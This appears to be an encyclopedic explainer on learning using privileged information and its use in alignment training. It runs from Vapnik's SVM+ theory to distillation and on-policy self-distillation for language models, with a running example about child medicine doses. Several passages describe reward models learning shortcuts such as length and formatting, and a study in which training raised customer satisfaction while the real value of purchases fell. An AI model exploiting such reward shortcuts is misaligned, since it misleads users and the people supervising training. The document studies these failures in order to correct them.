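# Learning using privileged information as a framework for alignment supervision

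## What privileged information is and where alignment training uses it

Learning using privileged information trains a machine-learning system with information it will not have once it is in use. The learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik introduced the method in 2006, and it is now a common way to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because the people who judge a model's answers know more than their verdicts record, and standard training uses only the verdicts. This extra knowledge includes their reasons, and may include a reference text, facts about the user, or how the advice worked out.

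### Pairs and triplets

Supervised learning usually starts from pairs (x, y), where the input x describes a case and the label y gives the right answer for it. The algorithm looks for a function that predicts y from x with as few errors as possible on new cases. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, start from triplets (x, x*, y) instead. The added term x* is any information a teacher can supply about the training case, and it is unavailable when the function is applied to new cases. Garg stresses in *COS 511* (2013), notes on one of Vapnik's lectures, that the final classifier is still a function of x alone.

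Two of Vapnik and Izmailov's examples come from medicine. In the first, a model predicts before an operation how a patient will be doing three weeks after it. The model can train on the records of past patients, which also include complications during surgery and symptoms in the two weeks after it. In the second, a model classifies biopsy images as cancerous or healthy. It can train with a pathologist's written report on each image, but a surgeon can't wait for a report during an operation.

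Whether information is privileged depends on whether the system will have it at the time of use. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why it might not: some features are too awkward to supply in a live system, and others do not exist yet, such as a shopper's click on a product the system has yet to recommend.

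### A question about a dose

Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much of a fever medicine to give a child but does not mention the child's weight. The safe dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram. An evaluator compares two answers while looking at the child's record, which gives a weight of 12 kilograms. One answer states the per-kilogram rule and asks what the child weighs. The other is a single line recommending 250 milligrams. The evaluator prefers the longer answer and writes, "It doses by weight. The flat dose is about twice what a child this size should have."

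Here x is the question with its two answers, y is the verdict, and x* is the weight together with the written reason. Throughout this imaginary training set, the better answers also happen to be longer, which will matter later.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators choose longer answers more often than shorter ones, and that later training amplifies even a slight skew. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looked for surface features like length in 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train four scoring models, and found an imbalance large enough for a model to learn from.

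### Learning what people want from their verdicts

Value learning means inferring what people want from their judgments. Its usual raw material is the preference comparison, in which an evaluator sees two answers and picks one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

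P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

A one-point lead for A thus corresponds to a 73% chance that the evaluator picks A. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the recorded choices. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's scores to train the assistant. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

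The weakness is that each comparison conveys at most one bit, as Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, and many scoring rules fit the same bits. "Prefer answers that dose by weight" and "prefer long answers" agree on every pair in the dose data, so the verdicts provide no evidence for the right rule over the other. Length in this case is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training without being what makes it right. Reward models do learn such shortcuts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that they often score long answers highly whether or not the answers help, and can also score answers more highly for bold text and exclamation marks.

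Exposing a shortcut takes an out-of-distribution test, whose conditions differ systematically from training, because the shortcut also works on cases like those in training. Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm. In every training comparison, the annotator prefers a large red box to a small blue one because the box has to hold toys, but a reward model can reach zero training error by using colour instead of size. Swapping the colours would expose this shortcut. For the dose question, the equivalent test would pair a short correct answer with a long wrong one.

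### What the evaluator knows and the model does not

A written reason is one of several signals that developers can use in training and withhold in deployment. The table lists the main ones, with the form each would take for the dose question.

| Signal | For the dose question |
|---|---|
| Rationale: the reason for a verdict | "Better because it doses by weight." |
| Critique: what is right or wrong in one response | "250 mg is far too much for 12 kg, and the answer never asks about weight." |
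| Reference answer | A pharmacist's model reply |
| Grading rubric | "Asks for the weight"; "does not give a flat dose" |
| Written principles | "Do not recommend a dose without the facts it depends on." |
| Hidden facts about the user or situation | The child weighs 12 kg |
| Later outcomes | What the parent gave, and how the child was the next day |
| Internal activations | A reading of the model's inner state suggesting that the stated dose is wrong |

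Reasons are the closest match to the pathologist's report in Vapnik's example. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) treats labels and rationales drawn from human replies as privileged because a new request for advice arrives without them. It also warns that a reason in natural language may justify a reply after the fact and leave out what actually produced it. This means x* can be an incorrect explanation of why y is right.

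Reference answers vary in detail. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) condensed worked solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 657 tokens (words or pieces of words), to a named strategy, a general framing of the problem, or just its category, at about 18 tokens. A rubric is less specific than any worked solution. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines it as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each covering one dimension such as correctness or safety. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) distinguish hard from soft privileged information. Hard information such as "the answer is 42" rules out nearly every response that does not arrive at 42, while soft information such as "advise the patient to find a mental health provider" leaves the wording, the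 structure and most of the content open.

Safety training relies on written principles because, as *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) observes, safety tasks typically have no reference answer. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) prepare one instruction for harmful requests and another for benign ones, and show them only to the teacher model.

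*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines hidden facts and later outcomes in a simulated shop. The customer has preferences that the sales assistant does not know, and the evaluator rates the conversation after learning whether the purchase met them. When the evaluator instead rated the conversation immediately, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell.

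Internal activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer, fit the definition less neatly. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations, to imitate a costly grader with web search. They then used the probes' outputs as the reward. A developer can also run the same probes on the finished model, as Prasad and colleagues do to choose among its answers. The outputs are privileged only in that the model never receives them as input.

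### Three ways for a signal to enter training

The same x* can have quite different effects depending on where a developer uses it. It can shape the student's targets, shape what the student's internal representation must predict, or inform whoever scores the student's attempts.

Shaping the targets requires two models. A teacher receives x* and produces predictions, and a student that receives only x learns to match them. Training a student on a teacher's output probabilities in this way is called distillation. It began as a means of compressing a large model into a small one, with both receiving the same input. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, turned it to Vapnik's purpose in three steps: train a teacher on pairs (x*, y), record its probabilities s for each training case, then train the student to minimise

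(1 − λ) · loss(y, student(x)) + λ · loss(s, student(x)).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between matching the teacher's probabilities and matching the true labels. The probabilities contain more information than a label because they also indicate which wrong answers came close. In on-policy self-distillation, the current version for language models, the teacher is a copy of the student with x* added to its prompt. It supplies target probabilities for every token of an answer the student has written.

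The loss in such methods is usually a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a)), summed over the possible outputs a.

KL divergence is zero when the teacher and student distributions are identical, and it is asymmetric. If a teacher splits its probability evenly between two wordings and the student splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51 with the teacher as P and 0.37 with the student as P. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities, which pushes the student to cover all the outputs that are plausible under the teacher's distribution. Reverse KL averages over the student's probabilities, which penalises the student for putting weight on outputs that are unlikely under the teacher's distribution.

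A developer can instead leave the targets unchanged and use x* to shape the representation, the internal description of x from which a model makes its predictions. In Vapnik and Izmailov's version, the student learns to predict features of x* from x, then builds its classifier on those predictions. Provodin and colleagues describe a related neural-network method in which two output heads share the same lower layers, only one head receives x*, and the developer discards that head after training. Hwang and colleagues use rationales in a similar way. A language encoder turns the evaluator's stated reason, which is needed only during training, into a direction in the reward model's representation space. Training then pushes the model to account for the evaluator's choice using the part of the representation that lies along that direction. In the dose example, the reward should then depend on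 whether an answer "doses by weight" and not on its length.

The remaining option is to give x* to the judge. A judge who knows that the child weighs 12 kilograms can score an answer correctly, while the assistant receives only the score. The assistant can then learn any behaviour that scores well without knowing the weight, such as asking for it.

Reinforcement learning often uses a second assessor, the critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. Training updates the model using the actual reward minus this prediction, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than expected. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) points out that the finished model runs without its critic, so the critic's inputs need not match the model's. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) give a critic the solved grid of a sudoku, while the model being trained sees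 only the puzzle. Giving a judge extra information changes which answers earn reward, whereas giving it to a critic makes the updates less noisy without changing the reward, under conditions that Venkatraman and colleagues spell out.

Bablani and colleagues used the same rubrics in two of these ways, as a reward and in a teacher's prompt. The rubrics come from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own grading criteria written by physicians. A rubric used as a reward gives one number per answer, while a teacher with the rubric in its prompt provides a target for every token. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.141 before training, 0.116 after training with the rubric as reward, and up to 0.213 after distillation from a teacher that had read it. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the gap was much smaller, with 0.193 for the reward and at most 0.215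 for distillation, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. Even so, how a rubric is used clearly matters, and a finding that rubrics help is hard to interpret without knowing how they were used.

### Four views of what the signal does

Vapnik and Izmailov argue that with a good teacher's explanations, a student needs far fewer examples to reach a given accuracy.

Provodin and colleagues doubt that any knowledge passes from the privileged information x* to the student, and attribute reported gains to other causes, such as longer training or a changed architecture.

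A third view is that the teacher's knowledge does pass to the student but can do harm, because a teacher acting on facts the student cannot see sets an example the student cannot follow. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting shortfall the imitation gap.

Venkatraman and colleagues take the view that privileged information should go to the judge or critic, where it can improve the scoring without becoming a target for the student to imitate.

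These views differ on a few questions that experiments can test, including whether the content of x* matters. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher the worked solution to a different mathematics problem, and the students did about as well as with the matching solution, or better. This result is hard to explain if the benefit comes from the solution itself.

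Another question is whether the student could in principle work out from x what the teacher took from x*. *RAIL* (2026) states that there is no imitation gap if, given what the student observes, the teacher's action does not depend on anything else the teacher observes. A dose teacher that can see the child's record does not meet this condition. If half the children in the data weigh 10 kilograms and half weigh 30, and the parents' messages do not reveal which, the teacher says 100 milligrams half the time and 300 the other half. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly will learn to guess between the two doses when it should ask for the child's weight.

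Developers also have to choose how much to show the teacher. Tian and colleagues found that, for their two larger students, showing the teacher only the final answer came within 0.2 points of showing it the full solution, but the smallest student did best when the teacher saw the full solution. *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites further work in which privileged teachers biased the student's solutions or suppressed its self-correction.

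Much of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Fu and colleagues point out that safety has no comparable privileged signal to serve as ground truth. An evaluator's reason for preferring one answer is a judgment, and a student can learn the mistakes in it as easily as the parts that are right.

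## The view that explanations speed up learning: theory and first methods

Human students are commonly believed to need far fewer examples than any learning machine, and Vapnik and Izmailov attribute the difference to teachers. In standard learning theory, a teacher only supplies the label y for each x, but a human teacher also explains, compares and comments. In his lecture slides *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, Vapnik adds emotional and metaphorical reasoning to this list. He argues that the right privileged information x* could cut the number of examples a learner needs to roughly its square root.

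### Fast and slow learning

The argument rests on bounds from statistical learning theory, which Vapnik developed with Alexey Chervonenkis. These bounds limit a classifier's error on new cases using two quantities: its error rate on the training data, and the capacity of the set of rules the learner chose it from. Capacity is usually measured by VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in the set can label in every possible way, which is three for straight lines in a plane. A high-capacity set contains a rule that fits almost any data, including noise, so a good fit to the training data is weaker evidence that the rule will work on new cases.

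If some rule in the set classifies every training example correctly, the bound on its error shrinks as h/n, where h is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples. If no rule does, the bound is the training error plus a term that shrinks only as √(h/n), again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Vapnik and Izmailov compare 320 examples at the fast rate with 100,000 at the slow rate, which give about the same bound because 1/320 is about 1/√100,000. Real data usually fall in the slow case because labels contain mistakes and x omits relevant information. The hope is that a teacher could make the fast rate achievable on a noisy problem.

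### An oracle for the hard examples

The case for that hope comes from the support vector machine, or SVM, a classification method that Vapnik helped to invent. An SVM scores a case as w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of the score. When a perfect rule exists, the SVM minimises ‖w‖² subject to

y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every example i,

which yields the rule with the widest margin between the two classes. On noisy data no w can meet all these constraints. The SVM then gives each example its own slack ξ_i ≥ 0, relaxes the constraint to y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i, and adds C times the sum of the slacks to the quantity it minimises. A slack above 1 means that the rule gets the example wrong.

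With ten features and 1,000 examples, the separable problem has ten weights to estimate. The noisy problem has the same ten weights plus 1,000 slacks, so it has more unknowns than examples. Most of the slacks will be zero, but training still has to determine which ones. Vapnik and Izmailov guess that these extra unknowns account for the slow rate.

To test the guess they imagine an oracle that supplies, for every training example, the slack ξ⁰ that the best rule in the set would have. The learner only has to find a rule that satisfies the constraints with those slacks filled in. Their Proposition 1 states that, with probability 1 − η,

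P(error) ≤ P(ξ⁰ > 1) + O*((h − ln η)/n),

where O* hides logarithmic factors. The first term is the error rate of the best rule itself. The learner therefore closes in on the best rule at the fast rate, even though the data are noisy. In preference data, if an evaluator clicked on the wrong answer by accident, the oracle would assign that comparison a large slack, and the learner would not bend its rule to fit it.

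No real teacher knows the slacks. What a teacher can supply is a description x* from which the learner can estimate them. A pathologist who writes that an image shows abnormal cells "of unclear origin" has marked it as a hard case. The learner now fits two functions together, a classifier on x and a slack function ξ(x*), the second drawn from a set with its own VC dimension h*. Proposition 2 gives

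P(error) ≤ P(ξ(x*) > 1) + O*((h + h* − ln η)/n).

Both capacities appear in the fast term, so the learner needs more examples when the teacher's descriptions call for a complicated slack function. The first term is a bigger difficulty because it involves the slack function that the learner has estimated, and in standard situations such an estimate approaches its best value only at the slow rate, √(h*/n). Proposition 2 alone therefore does not establish the fast rate. Vapnik and Izmailov answer that a well-chosen x* can make the slacks quicker to learn, and that good teachers differ from poor ones in how well they choose it.

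### SVM+

SVM+, which Vapnik introduced in 2006, puts the idea into practice with a linear slack function, w*·x* + d. Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, state the problem as follows. Minimise

½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C · Σ (w*·x*_i + d)

subject, for every example i, to

y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·x*_i + d)

w*·x*_i + d ≥ 0.

The first term widens the margin of the classifier, as in an ordinary SVM. The second, which an ordinary SVM lacks, limits the capacity of the slack function, so a larger γ forces a simpler relation between the teacher's description and the difficulty of the example. The third penalizes slack, and a larger C increases the penalty. The first constraint lets an example miss the margin by at most the slack computed from its description, and the second keeps slacks from going negative. If x* has five features, six numbers replace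 the 1,000 free slacks of the earlier example, and the finished classifier, w·x + b, uses none of them.

Vapnik and Izmailov call this mechanism similarity control. An SVM can replace w·x with a kernel, a function that measures how alike two examples are. SVM+ has two kernels, one for the inputs and one for the teacher's descriptions. Two biopsy images may have quite different pixels but nearly the same report. Because the slack depends only on the report, SVM+ has to treat the two images as about equally hard.

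A teacher who provides poor privileged information need not do much damage. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, points out that the possible solutions of SVM+ include those of the ordinary SVM, and that driving γ towards zero amounts to rejecting the privileged information. However, SVM+ needs more tuning than an SVM because it has four settings to choose instead of two.

The first experiments produced large gains in some cases and none in others. Vapnik reports a test on proteins, where x was the amino-acid sequence, x* was the protein's three-dimensional structure, and the task was to distinguish one protein family from another. Structure is slow and difficult to determine, so it makes sense to use it only in training. In nine of 77 such tasks, SVM+ cut the error rate at least fivefold, and in eleven it made no difference. The error fell from 43.3 to 6.7 percent on one pair of families but stayed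 at 36.2 percent on another. A classifier with access to the structures made no errors on either pair, so even an x* that fully determines the answer can fail to help a student that has only x.

A stranger experiment, on telling handwritten fives from eights in 10 by 10 pixel images, used impressions instead of measurements. For each digit, x* was a prose portrait that described it as though it were a person, such as "aggressive and ruthless, eager to dominate everybody". Vapnik lists the 31 numerical scales used to code such portraits, among them hard, soft, mysterious and light-minded. Gavrilov describes a version in which the researchers converted poetic descriptions of the digits into 21 features, including tilt to the right and stability. Ding and Akoglu (2026), in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, count the digit and protein experiments among the method's compelling successes.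 They also complain that its theory describes when privileged information helps but offers no principles for constructing it, so researchers must find a good x* by trial and error.

### When the fast rate holds

Pechyony and Vapnik prove the fast rate under certain conditions. They study Privileged ERM, a simplified relative of SVM+ in which the learner picks a classifier and a slack function together to minimise their joint training loss. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the rule that does best on the training data.) The main assumption, which is strong, is that some slack function of x* exactly reproduces the best classifier's losses on every possible example. If it does, and a learner can solve the joint problem at rate 1/n, the classifier also approaches the best one at rate 1/n. Without the assumption, the classifier still converges quickly, but its guarantee is relative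 to the best slack function compatible with some classifier, which may be much worse than the best classifier.

Their worked example has four possible inputs on a line, and the best available rule is wrong 24.8 percent of the time. A rival rule, which labels two of the inputs differently, is wrong 25.1 percent of the time. A learner that counts errors cannot reliably separate the two until it has seen about 56,000 examples, and it learns at the slow rate until then. The teacher's x* rules out the rival, because no slack function in the teacher's set matches the rival's pattern of mistakes, and the best one that would permit the rival is wrong half the time. The bound then shrinks at the fast rate from about a dozen examples onwards.

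Part of the proof later turned out to be wrong. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the capacity of the joint problem is the sum of the two separate capacities. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the classifiers and slack functions each have VC dimension d but together have 3d, rather than the claimed 2d. For the case in which every prediction is either right or wrong, the paper proves that the joint capacity is at most about 13.8 times (d + d* + 1), where d is the capacity of the classifiers and d* that of the slack functions. The sum is therefore still the right order of magnitude in this case, but with a larger constant.

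A more damaging result in the same paper limits when the method can be guaranteed to improve on learning from x alone. Sharoni and Sabato treat the slack function as a rule for which training examples to ignore, and compare the best error guarantees with and without it. The guarantee with privileged information can be better only if d* is no more than about 2.25 times d. This excludes many of the most natural uses. If x is a low-resolution photograph and x* is the same scene in high resolution, the privileged side has far more capacity than the ordinary side. Free text can have the same problem. A pathologist's few stock phrases make a low-capacity x*, but an evaluator's written reason, encoded by a language model as thousands of numbers, does not, unless the developer restricts what the learner can do with it. The result covers worst-case guarantees for one algorithm, and Sharoni and Sabato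 suggest that privileged information could still help in practice by identifying outliers, which would make the optimisation easier.

Their sufficient condition for an improvement also never holds when a rule in the set already fits the training data perfectly. This matters for value learning because several rules can fit the same verdicts. In the imaginary dose data, the length rule and the dosing rule both fit every verdict without slack, so even an oracle would give the learner no reason to choose one over the other. In Pechyony and Vapnik's example, the two rules made different mistakes, and the teacher exploited that difference. The slack argument is useful when verdicts are noisy, but it is of little use when they are all correct and only ambiguous.

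### Learning to predict the explanation

Vapnik and Izmailov's second mechanism, knowledge transfer, uses the content of the explanation more directly. Its premise is that the teacher's language is specialised. Pixels can describe faces, buildings or tumours, so a classifier of pixels has to be chosen from a very rich set of rules. A pathologist's vocabulary describes only the growth of cancer cells, so a much simpler set may be enough, and simpler rules take fewer examples to learn. Vapnik and Izmailov measure a teacher's potential by dividing the capacity of the rules on x by that of the rules on x*.

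The procedure has three stages.

1. Train a classifier on the pairs (x*, y), and break it into a small number of parts, each a function of x*. In the simplest version the parts are just the features of x*.
2. For each part, fit a regression that predicts its value from x.
3. Train the final classifier on the predicted parts, with or without the original features of x.

In the biopsy case, one part might be the degree of cell proliferation that the report describes. The student learns to estimate proliferation from the image, and then to diagnose from the estimate. Splitting the problem should help because each part can be simpler to predict than the whole diagnosis, and all n examples are available for each regression. However, Vapnik and Izmailov expect no improvement from transferring a linear rule on x*, because it has only one part, its overall score, and predicting that score from x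 is in general as hard as the original problem.

Vapnik and Izmailov also state that the rule in the privileged space cannot be better than the best possible rule on x, because all the information originates in x. On this account, a teacher can reduce the number of examples the student needs but cannot improve the best performance the student can reach. The reasoning is sound when the teacher writes x* by looking at x, as a pathologist does. It does not fit their own example of surgery, where x* includes complications that arise after the surgeon has recorded x. Those complications can predict the outcome better than any pre-operative record, and a student who sees only x cannot recover the difference. The same applies to the child's weight in the dose example.

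Their experiment with aerial cameras falls between these cases. A wide-view camera covers ground quickly at low resolution, and a narrow-view camera, available only in training, shows more detail. The task was to detect whether a target was present. Vapnik and Izmailov computed 15 features from the wide view and 116 from the narrow one, trained regressions to predict all 116 from the 15, and added the predictions to the student's inputs. They trained on between 64 and 192 examples, averaging over 50 random subsets at each size. At the largest size, knowledge transfer closed almost 70 percent of the error gap between a classifier using only the wide view and one with the narrow view, but the classifier with the real narrow-view features still made half as many errors as the one with predicted features. The benefit also grew with the size of the training set, which is a little surprising for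 a method meant to reduce the number of examples needed, though the 116 regressions need data too.

### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz and colleagues, a group that included Vapnik, replaced the splitting and regression with the three-step distillation described earlier, which they call generalized distillation. Besides λ, the imitation weight that balances the teacher's probabilities against the true labels, the method has a second setting, the temperature T. It divides the teacher's raw scores before the conversion to probabilities:

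s_i = softmax(f_t(x*_i) / T).

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If a teacher scores two classes at 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 98 percent at a temperature of 1 and 73 percent at a temperature of 4. Higher temperatures make the teacher's relative uncertainty between classes easier to see. Model compression uses a flexible teacher to train a simple student, whereas in Vapnik's setting the teacher can be simpler than the student because it has a rich description x*.

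Lopez-Paz and colleagues recast the speed argument for this method. Let S and T* stand for the capacities of the student's and the teacher's sets of rules. A student learning alone has an excess error of order

S/√n + ε_s,

where ε_s is the error that remains however much data it gets. With a teacher, the order becomes

(S + T*)/n^α + ε_t + ε_l,

where ε_t is the teacher's own remaining error, ε_l is the student's remaining error in matching the teacher, and α lies between ½ and 1. The teacher helps if its capacity is small, if it makes few errors of its own, and if α exceeds ½, so that the student learns faster from probabilities than from labels. All three are assumptions. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe that the last is generally true, on the ground that probabilities carry more information per example than labels do, but they do not prove it. The term ε_l also deserves attention, because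 it will be large whenever the teacher relies on something that x does not reveal, and more data will not reduce it.

Their simulations show how much depends on the kind of x*. In each, a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) had 50 features and 200 training examples, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested it on 10,000 new cases, with λ and T both set to 1. They repeated each simulation 100 times. Later reruns have put the cause of the gains in dispute, but the original accuracies, in percent, were these:

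| What x* contains | Classifier with x* at test | Student without a teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance from the class boundary, where labels are noisy | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| The features without the noise that x has | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| The three features that matter, the same in every case | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Three features that matter, different in each case | 96 | 55 | 56 |

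The first simulation is close to the oracle argument. The teacher takes a single number as input, so 200 noisy labels are plenty to train it, and the probabilities it passes to the student are almost free of labelling noise. The simulation also qualifies Vapnik and Izmailov's pessimism about linear rules. The student benefited from learning to match one overall score because that score was less noisy than the labels.

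In the second, the teacher receives a clean version of a blurred input. The gain of two points was not statistically significant. The noise in x is independent of x*, so the teacher can't give the student any information that would help it correct for the noise, which is also present at test time.

Comparing the last two is useful for anyone collecting evaluators' reasons. When the same three features decide every case, the student learns from the teacher which 47 to ignore, and its accuracy rises from 89% to 97%. Rationales that all come down to "it doses by weight" are similar. When a different three features decide each case, the teacher does nearly as well as before, but the student learns almost nothing because x does not indicate which three apply. Reasons that cite a new consideration every time, with no pattern the student could detect in the question, would have the same problem.

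The results on real data were also mixed. With handwritten digits, where x* was the full image and x was a version shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, distillation clearly improved accuracy with 300 or 500 training examples, but the benefit faded as the number grew. With colour photographs, where x was a noisy copy of x*, distilling on the 300 labelled images did not help. The student improved only when the teacher also labelled the rest of the 50,000 training images. This is useful in practice, but the improvement comes from having more labelled data rather than from learning more from each example.

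### How large the speed-up is in practice

Recent work has found speed-ups of very different sizes. Ding and Akoglu trained a tabular foundation model, a network that takes in a whole table of data and makes predictions about new rows, to detect outliers. Such models train on synthetic tables, so the developer knows the program that generated each one. Ding and Akoglu gave the model an encoding of that program during training and had it learn to reconstruct the encoding from the table, much as in knowledge transfer. On a benchmark of 57 real datasets, the model after 650 epochs (rounds of training) was statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary one after 920, and after 700 from an ordinary one after 1,050. This suggests a saving of around 30 percent, though failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing equality. Such a saving is useful when training is expensive, but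 it is far smaller than a reduction from 100,000 to 320. The form of x* also mattered, as the benefit disappeared when they encoded the same programs with off-the-shelf language models.

At the other extreme, *CoT Information* (2025) compares learning from final answers alone with learning from answers plus the reasoning steps that lead to them. In its simulations, the learner picked at random among all the rules consistent with the training data and was scored only on the final answer. Seeing the steps cut the number of examples it needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000, in line with a theoretical prediction of about 600. The learner considers only rules that fit the data perfectly, so there are no slacks. The steps help because a wrong rule can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and a learner that sees the correct steps can reject that rule. This mechanism, unlike the oracle's,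 could in principle separate "doses by weight" from "is longer".

Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, object that all the earlier guarantees are specific to particular algorithms and combine two questions. One is how much better a learner could do if it always had x*, which they call the potential of the information. The other is how much of that advantage remains when x* is removed. They estimate the potential from training data alone. They average exp(−λ × training error) over all candidate rules, where λ here sets how heavily errors count. The average is large when many candidates fit the data well. Their measure is the logarithm of this average with x* minus the logarithm without it.

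Bokov and colleagues tried the measure on two small problems. In the first, the learner had to locate two overlapping clusters from eight points, and x* named the cluster each point came from. Across different degrees of overlap, the measure correlated at 0.911 with the improvement on test data. In the second, labels near a circular boundary were unreliable, and x* gave the learner each of 50 points' closeness to the boundary so that it could discount the doubtful labels, as in SVM+. When they added noise to x*, the measure and the gain in accuracy shrank towards zero together. In both problems, however, the model uses the same parameters with and without x*, so they could remove x* without translating what the model had learned into another form. This is not possible for a student that has to reproduce the behaviour of a better-informed teacher. They also caution that high potential does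 not guarantee a good result after deployment.

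## The same view for language models: a model taught by a better-informed copy of itself

In generalized distillation, a developer must first train a teacher on x*. A large language model can skip that step because it can use new information as soon as it appears in the prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use, where the model reads a request and must pick the right call to a piece of software. The model solved 42% of the tasks unaided and all of them when its prompt included an expert's demonstration for the same request. In on-policy self-distillation, which four research groups proposed in January and February 2026, one copy of the model sees the demonstration and teaches another copy that doesn't.

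### One number per response

The method responds to a weakness in the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach reasoning. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, the model writes several responses to a problem and a program checks each final answer. Each response's update is scaled by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight responses are right, the right ones get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. (Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation.) Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so training discourages every step of a wrong solution, even if the only mistake is on the last line.

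If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* that within 100 training steps, more than half of GRPO's batches had no variation in reward.

Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, compares this kind of training to playing chess without a coach and hearing only whether you won. Watching a grandmaster is more informative, but a novice rarely reaches the positions in a grandmaster's games. Lu instead has a strong teacher model grade every token of the student's own attempt, much as a chess engine labels each move from blunder to brilliant. This requires a separate teacher that is already better at the task.

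Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out that the training environment often provides more information than the reward conveys. When a program crashes, the environment can report a division by zero on line 73, but standard reinforcement learning reduces that report to a reward of zero. Instead, they put the report in the prompt of a copy of the model and use that copy to grade the original model's output.

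### The algorithm

On-policy self-distillation repeats four steps.

1. The student receives the problem x alone and writes a response y.
2. The teacher, a copy of the model with x* added to its prompt, reads y and computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. It does this in one pass and writes nothing itself.
3. At each position, the algorithm measures the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's.
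4. An update to the student's weights reduces the average divergence. It treats the teacher's probabilities as constants, since otherwise the teacher could drift towards the student and ignore x*.

The loss is

L(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) · Σ_t D( π_T(· | x, x*, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ) ].

Here π_θ is the student with weights θ, π_T is the teacher, y_<t is the part of the response before position t, and |y| is the response's length in tokens. D is a divergence such as forward KL; reverse KL swaps the two distributions. E averages over the training problems and over responses the student itself writes.

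Hübotter and colleagues ask an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it writes one that includes n. The privileged information, x*, is the comment "Don't include n." Although the teacher sees no corrected program, its probabilities differ from the student's mainly at the few tokens where the correction belongs. Any text can serve as x*, including a safety instruction.

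Training on the student's own responses matters because a student trained only on a teacher's solutions never practises continuing from its own mistakes, so errors build up. Song and Zheng trace this argument to DAgger, an imitation-learning method in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches. If a learner trains only on the expert's situations and errs there at a small rate ε, its shortfall over T steps can grow as εT² in the worst case. Labels on the learner's own situations improve this bound, provided the expert knows how to recover from the learner's mistakes. That condition can fail for language models, since Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can mislead after a wrong start.

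Two experiments separate the quality of the teacher from the benefit of using the student's own responses. Shenfeld and colleagues trained students offline on responses written by the demonstration-informed teacher. This beat imitating the demonstrations but consistently did worse than the on-policy method with the same teacher. On programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues reached 42.7% by training on the informed teacher's successful answers and 48.8% with self-distillation.

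### Forward or reverse KL

Reverse KL has the neater theory. Hübotter and colleagues show that its gradient has the same form as a reinforcement-learning update, with a separate advantage for each candidate token:

A_t(v) = log( π_T(v | x, x*, y_<t) / π_θ(v | x, y_<t) ).

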